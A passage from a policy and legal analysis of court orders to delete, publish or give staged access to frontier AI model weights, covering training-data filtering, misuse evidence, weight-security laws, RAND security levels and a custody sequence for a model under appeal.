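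The likely reason is that unlearning tends to leave the knowledge in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool may be less safe than it looks. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones, which can probably infer more of the missing information.

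Filtering training data can do little for a forced release, because the model has already been trained. A judge could order the developer to train a new version on filtered data and release that instead. For a leading model, this would cost about as much as replacing it after a deletion order, and the public would get a different model from the one the case was about.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a very large model. Before it published K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) adds that it also removed such material from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot wanted to avoid raising the limit of what freely available models can do. Constantin gives the results of its in-house test, in which models tried to exploit real software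 flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. This is much less than O'Brien and colleagues achieved with biology, probably in large part because a model needs particular facts to help with a virus, while much of hacking is programming, a skill Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks.

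On Moonshot's own test, the cuts were just enough to keep the published model, K3.1 Pro, below DeepSeek's model. The uncut version would have set a new record for open models. But on AISI's networks, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. By that measure, Moonshot did raise the limit of what open models can do, and it might have raised it further without the cuts. A developer's in-house test is therefore weak evidence for a court deciding whether a release adds risk.

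The comparison with DeepSeek also shows a weakness in the idea of marginal risk. If each developer may go slightly beyond the last, no single release adds much risk, but ten releases that each add 5 per cent raise the total by 63 per cent. A judge who orders one release need not worry much about this, but a legislature that required every developer to publish, as interfluidity proposes, would have to consider the total.

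### Evidence of misuse

Criminals use open-weight models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to private models.

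Nobody appears to have published the share of these attacks that used open weights, and the NCSC's wording does not separate those attacks from ones made through resellers. The share would be hard to measure because the developer of a private model can search its records for abuse and report what it finds, while a criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no such records with anyone. Counts of known cases therefore probably understate the use of open weights. The resellers also show that keeping weights private does not prevent misuse, so a judge weighing publication should not assume that the private model is perfectly safe.

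The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. This supports a low estimate of the marginal risk so far, but familiar attacks do more damage when they cost less. For hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

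The evidence is also very recent. Three weeks before the November warning, the NCSC said in its annual report that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, the open-weight model that matches Mythos 5 had not yet been published.

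The link to open weights is much clearer for abusive images. People could download and adapt the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues found on hosting sites. A company that offered the same generator only through accounts could have blocked many of those uses.

### What the public gains from open weights

AISI warns about open weights but also relies on them for some of its safety research. Researchers who have the weights can look inside a model, alter it and see what changes. They can also repeat an experiment years later without asking the developer to keep an old version running. A two-year-old model is a good candidate for release for this research. Millions of people used GPT-4, for example, and outsiders could learn a lot from its weights about how it worked, at little risk.

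Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own machines to check its software without sharing the code. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

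Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, takes a similar view to Papadatos. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), he warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender who lets an AI system change a hospital's network has to worry about breaking it, while an attacker does not. This makes early access for defenders more valuable than simultaneous access for everybody, though it doesn't mean defenders should never have the weights.

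Competition is another benefit. Customers can move an open-weight model to a cheaper host, and the original developer cannot raise the price or withdraw it. But voluntary releases already provide much of this benefit. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3, which was voluntarily released, had practically matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with scores of 94.1 and 95.5. A forced release would add more in a field where one company had a lasting lead and nobody else was publishing models.

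The argument about power is harder to settle with measurements. If a few companies control the best models, they and their governments can decide who may use them. In June 2026 a single letter from Lutnick led to every customer losing access to Fable, while people who ran open-weight models were unaffected. Published weights protect against that kind of dependence, but only for those who can afford the hardware. K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion weights, so it needs almost three terabytes of memory even at one byte per weight. Smaller models catch up with time, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

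These benefits shrink as a model ages, much as the risks do. If criminals gain nothing from o1 because they can download a better model, most businesses gain nothing from it either. A forced release is most attractive when the useful ability and the dangerous one are different. For example, a model that reads cancer scans may be years ahead of any public model and still be no help to a hacker.

### What staged access could provide

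Many of the people who want a model's weights need only some of what the weights would let them do:

| Purpose | Would staged access be enough? |
|---|---|
| Measuring errors, bias or willingness to help with crimes | Yes, if the developer cannot choose the questions or block the results |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Usually, but not for organisations that cannot send their code outside |
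| Studying the inside of a model | Partly, if researchers can examine and alter a copy on the developer's machines |
| Repeating an experiment years later | Only if the developer must keep the model |
| Building a competing product | No, although a paid licence could allow it |
| Independence from the developer and its government | No |

Staged access for defenders already exists. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A court could widen such a scheme by having an independent body choose the partners instead of the developer. That body could admit small hospitals and researchers critical of the company, whom the company might prefer to leave out.

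Safety researchers have a stronger claim to the weights than most applicants, because they cannot learn what happens inside the model from its answers alone. They could still do much of this work in a secure facility, where they could run their own experiments on the weights but not copy them out. This would be slower than working on their own computers, and fewer people would have access, which might exclude a student with an unusual idea.

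Competitors and people who distrust the developer need the weights themselves. A judge could order staged access for them now and publication later, once independent tests show that open-weight models have caught up on the dangerous skills. The testers should run the model without its outer safeguards, and again after trying to retrain it for harm, because attackers would use it in those forms. The judge should not set a publication date in advance. A five-month wait would have been about right for Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, but the next model may keep its lead for longer.

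## Carrying out either order while keeping the weights secure

Carrying out an order for deletion, publication or staged access requires people to handle the weights, and each new person with access could leak them. Developers of the most capable models have legal duties to prevent leaks, but the laws that impose those duties do not specify what happens when a court orders a model published or destroyed.

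### The duties as they stand in late 2026

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law sets no minimum level of security, so each company chooses its own measures. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a company fails to follow them.

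The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule on weights in almost the same words, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither state law is certain to survive, because a presidential executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names these two as possible prime targets.

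The European rules are more detailed. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. Under the code's security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage, raise an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device, and run background checks on people with access. These duties last until the weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to demand access to models, on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*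 (2025).

US export law no longer has a rule written specifically for weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful private models, but the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November through a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule's controls cover chips, chipmaking and data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department can still require a licence for a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

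At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI developers also voluntarily committed to protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Once a company writes that commitment into the framework that SB 53 requires, breaking it carries a penalty.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for these promises comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. Each level describes the attacker that a developer's defences should be able to stop:

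| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten skilled people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
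| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Nobody can promise to stop the last kind of attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* claims only that defences at level 5 "could plausibly thwart" one. The EU code calls for defences against insiders and against outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That is nearly the same as RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model could do.

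A model is only as secure as its least protected copy. If a developer defends its data centre at level 4 but a court orders a copy sent to an expert whose office is defended at level 2, a competent criminal can now steal the model.

### Whether a forced release would breach these duties

Publishing weights under a court order probably would not violate SB 53. The law addresses "unauthorized" transfers, and a court-ordered transfer looks authorised, although SB 53 does not define the word. It also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which seems to leave a copyright judge's remedies intact. Under the same clause, SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so a developer could not use it as an excuse to disobey the judge. New York's law has an equivalent clause.

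The developer's own framework could be a bigger obstacle if it rules out publishing a model above a certain level of danger. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the fines a court can impose for contempt.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. This requirement may not apply when a developer publishes the unchanged weights of a model that the public can already use through an app, even though publishing them removes most of the safeguards. A judge who wants a new assessment should therefore order one.

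The European code is more likely to conflict with a release order. Its security commitment ends when the weights are published, so publishing them does not in itself breach it. But a developer must update its risk assessment before any material change in how people can use the model, and publishing the weights is surely such a change. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, so a developer could not comply with both the code and an order to publish within two weeks. If the assessment then found an unacceptable risk, the code would require further safeguards, and few safeguards work on published weights.

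The security commitment would probably no longer cover an old model like GPT-4, which is less capable than several open-weight models. Whether it covers Claude Mythos 5 is less clear. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 on some hacking tests, but the exemption requires the private model to be inferior, and the code does not specify whether that means inferior overall or in every dangerous skill.

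### Whether export law would forbid publication

In most cases, publishing a model's weights would not violate US export controls. The regulations do not apply to technology or software that is already "published", which includes anything posted on a website open to everyone, with no restrictions on sharing it further. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not control published weights. Unless the Commerce Department has imposed a special control on a model, its developer can normally post the weights without a licence, as several American companies have done.

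The answer is uncertain if Commerce has already sent a letter like the one in June. If a court had ordered Anthropic to publish Claude Fable 5 that week, Anthropic could have argued that the regulations stop applying once the weights are published. Commerce could have replied that the upload was itself an unlicensed export, because the weights were still private when it began.

Commerce has the stronger position in practice, whichever side is right about the law. A wilful breach of export law can carry up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would upload the weights to test the argument. Commerce's position on access also makes publication hard to defend, because if the department would not let foreigners query a model, it would be very unlikely to let them download the weights.

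### When two authorities disagree

A company must obey an injunction until a court changes it, even if the company thinks it is wrong. But a court order protects the company only against authorities that have to respect it.

A federal court's order prevails over a state security law. In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that state law cannot prohibit compliance with a federal court's decree. SB 53 also gives way to federal law by its own terms. A state court's order does not prevail over federal law, so if Musk had won an order to publish GPT-4 from the California court where he first sued, a federal export control would have overridden it.

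Neither a federal judge in a copyright case nor the Commerce Department outranks the other. The department would not be a party to the case, so the judge could not simply declare its licence requirement void. The developer should apply for a licence and ask the judge to postpone publication until Commerce decides. If Commerce refuses, the developer has a good defence to contempt, because courts do not punish people for failing to do what they cannot do. That defence should also cover acts the developer could carry out only by committing a crime, but it is safer for the order to make publication conditional on a licence from the start.

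An American court and a European regulator can each require a developer to follow its own law, even when the two laws conflict. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), which concerned evidence held in France, the Supreme Court ruled that a foreign ban on disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it, though the court should consider the foreign country's interests. The developer may therefore have to pay a penalty in one jurisdiction for obeying an order from the other.

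No court has applied any of these principles to model weights. Courts also have not decided whether a court order makes a transfer "authorized" under SB 53, or whether publishing an export-controlled model breaks the law.

### The new access that deletion creates

A deleted file cannot leak, but carrying out a deletion order can expose the weights, because the developer first has to find every copy, describe each one and let outsiders check the work.

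The inventory would be useful to a thief because it gives the location of every copy, including forgotten ones with weak protection. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A developer that follows the EU code already has such a list and guards it. A court file is usually open to the public, so the developer should file the hashes openly and the locations under seal.

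Giving auditors and experts access to the weights increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking or losing the weights in a given year. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak or loss is about 1 per cent. If a lawsuit adds another forty, counting each side's experts, an auditor and the staff of an escrow firm, the chance rises to almost 5 per cent. The risk may be higher for a court expert than for an employee, because the expert's office has not spent years preparing for attempts to steal the weights.

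The EU code has sensible rules for outside evaluators. They can examine a model closely, including the version with the fewest safeguards, but the developer must secure that access. The evaluators must also have their own security procedures and protect commercial secrets. A court could adopt the same conditions and have the expert work on the developer's machines.

Keeping the weights on those machines does not fully protect a developer's techniques, which can be among its most valuable secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An expert who consults for a rival will still remember an unusual training method after the case ends. This is a good reason for the judge to appoint one neutral expert instead of letting each side bring a team. The losing side then cannot check the expert's work,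 so the judge should have the expert record every test and let both sides propose prompts.

Under an export control like June's, an expert who is a foreign national would need a licence to examine the model, even in a California office.

**Escrow agents** are firms that keep something valuable for two parties who do not trust each other. Many store software code in case a supplier goes bankrupt, but few have had to defend a file that a foreign intelligence service wants. SB 53's duties fall on those who train frontier models, so a firm that only stores one has no duty under that law, however dangerous the model is. The court therefore has to write the security duties into its order and the agent's contract.

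Splitting the encryption key makes the choice of agent less critical. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key into three shares, so that any two can unlock the file but not one alone. The developer keeps one share, the agent another, and a court-appointed officer the third. A thief who breaks into the agent's building gets a file they can't read. If one holder loses a share, the other two can still recover the model.

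### When another duty forbids destruction

Courts expect companies to keep evidence for a current or foreseeable lawsuit. If a judge orders a company to destroy a model that is evidence in another case, obeying the order could expose the company to sanctions in that case.

A dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows how a court can handle such a conflict. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was overseeing evidence in the *New York Times*'s copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI put the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Its duty to keep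 new logs ended that September, except for certain accounts, but it had to retain the logs it had already saved.

The dispute suggests that a court will put preservation first during a case, even over a legal duty to delete. The FTC also let a company delay deletion to keep evidence, as did Anthropic's settlement with authors. The *Times* had also asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed, which was consistent with wanting evidence kept until then.

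The comparison with chat logs has two limits. The court could reduce the burden by having OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, but a sample of a model's weights would be useless, because a tenth of the file will not run. Theft also has different consequences, because stolen chat logs can expose the people in them, while stolen weights give the thief a leading model's abilities. A judge asked to preserve weights should therefore first ask whether saved outputs and test results would be enough.

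They often will in a case about what a chatbot told a customer, but they may not if the case is about what the model memorised, because a new prompt could recover a passage that earlier prompts missed.

Duties to keep records usually don't conflict with deleting a model, because a company can keep the documents after erasing the weights. The EU code requires developers to keep descriptions of a model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. A conflict can arise when a deletion order is worded very broadly. The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica, for example, could have covered a safety report on a model. An order should explicitly exempt such records.

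Incident investigations are harder to reconcile with deletion. The code requires a developer to find the root cause of a serious incident, including what inputs the model received and how its safeguards failed. The developer must submit its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a court has the model destroyed before then, the developer may have to report that it can no longer determine the cause.

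A deletion order can also conflict with a company's own promises. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. A court order would override that promise, but a judge should know about it, because an archive holds copies that a search of the developer's working servers would miss.

### A sequence for a model under appeal

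Suppose a jury finds that a developer's newest model has memorised 300 novels. The judge orders the model destroyed, and the developer files an appeal that will take fourteen months. The model is better at finding software flaws than any open-weight model. Other authors are suing over the same model in another state, and the European Commission has asked to examine it.

An appeal does not automatically suspend an injunction, so the developer has to ask for a stay. The judge should grant one for the destruction itself, because winning the appeal would be of little use if the model had already been destroyed. The judge can attach conditions to the stay, and the following order of steps keeps both outcomes possible.

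1. **Freeze.** On the first day, the developer stops making new copies, licensing the model, fine-tuning it or using its outputs to train others. Every new derivative would make a later deletion harder. The chatbot itself may not have to stop. If it earns $30 million a month, fourteen months offline would cost $420 million, while 300 novels at the $3,000 each that Anthropic paid come to $900,000. The judge could let the service continue with a filter against reciting the novels, and require a bond to cover the authors' losses.
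2. **Isolate.** In the first week, the developer removes the weights from laptops and test machines and blocks transfers from the servers that remain. This comes before the inventory because an inventory takes weeks, and an employee who learns that a file is about to disappear has a reason to save a copy.
3. **List.** By the end of the first month, the developer gives the court's expert its register of copies, with locations under seal. Without a list, nobody can tell later whether a copy has gone missing.
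4. **Test for dangerous capabilities.** Independent evaluators spend at least 20 business days on the version with the fewest safeguards. Their results determine which of RAND's attackers the custodian has to withstand, and whether anybody outside should get access. In this case they find that the model's hacking skills would interest a foreign state, so an ordinary escrow firm will not do.
5. **Settle the evidence.** The judge notifies the other court and the Commission and gives them 30 days to explain what they need. The expert runs the memorisation tests for both lawsuits at once, which avoids a second round of access. The appeal does not itself require the model, because appeals judges normally work from the record of the trial, but a retrial might. The Commission wants to run its own safety tests, which it can do before the model goes offline.
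6. **Hold in custody.** The developer makes two encrypted copies and stores them offline at separate sites, since a single disk could fail and delete the model by accident. The safest place may be the developer's own buildings, which already have the strongest defences. The split key prevents it from quietly using the copies. If the judge has stopped the service, the developer then erases everything else. If the service continues, the working copies remain a target for thieves, and the judge has accepted that risk for the sake of the $420 million.
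7. **Delete or grant access.** The last step depends on the appeal.

If the developer wins outright, it gets the key back and the restrictions end. If the appeals court upholds the destruction order, the developer still has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Once Supreme Court review is no longer possible and the other court has released its hold, the developer erases any working copies. The key holders destroy at least two of the three shares, and then the expert oversees the erasure of the encrypted files. If the other court still needs the model, the service ends and the copies stay in custody only for that court's use.

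The appeals court might also agree that the model infringes copyright but find destruction disproportionate. The judge could then order a paid licence for the novels and give approved researchers staged access to study what the model has memorised. The evaluators should repeat their tests first, because fourteen months is long enough for open-weight models to catch up and for people to find new ways around the safeguards.

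For an order to publish, the first six steps would be the same. Before the seventh, the developer would have to finish its European risk assessment and get a written answer from Commerce on whether it needs a licence. As with any forced release, publication should also wait until every appeal is over, even if the tests show little danger.
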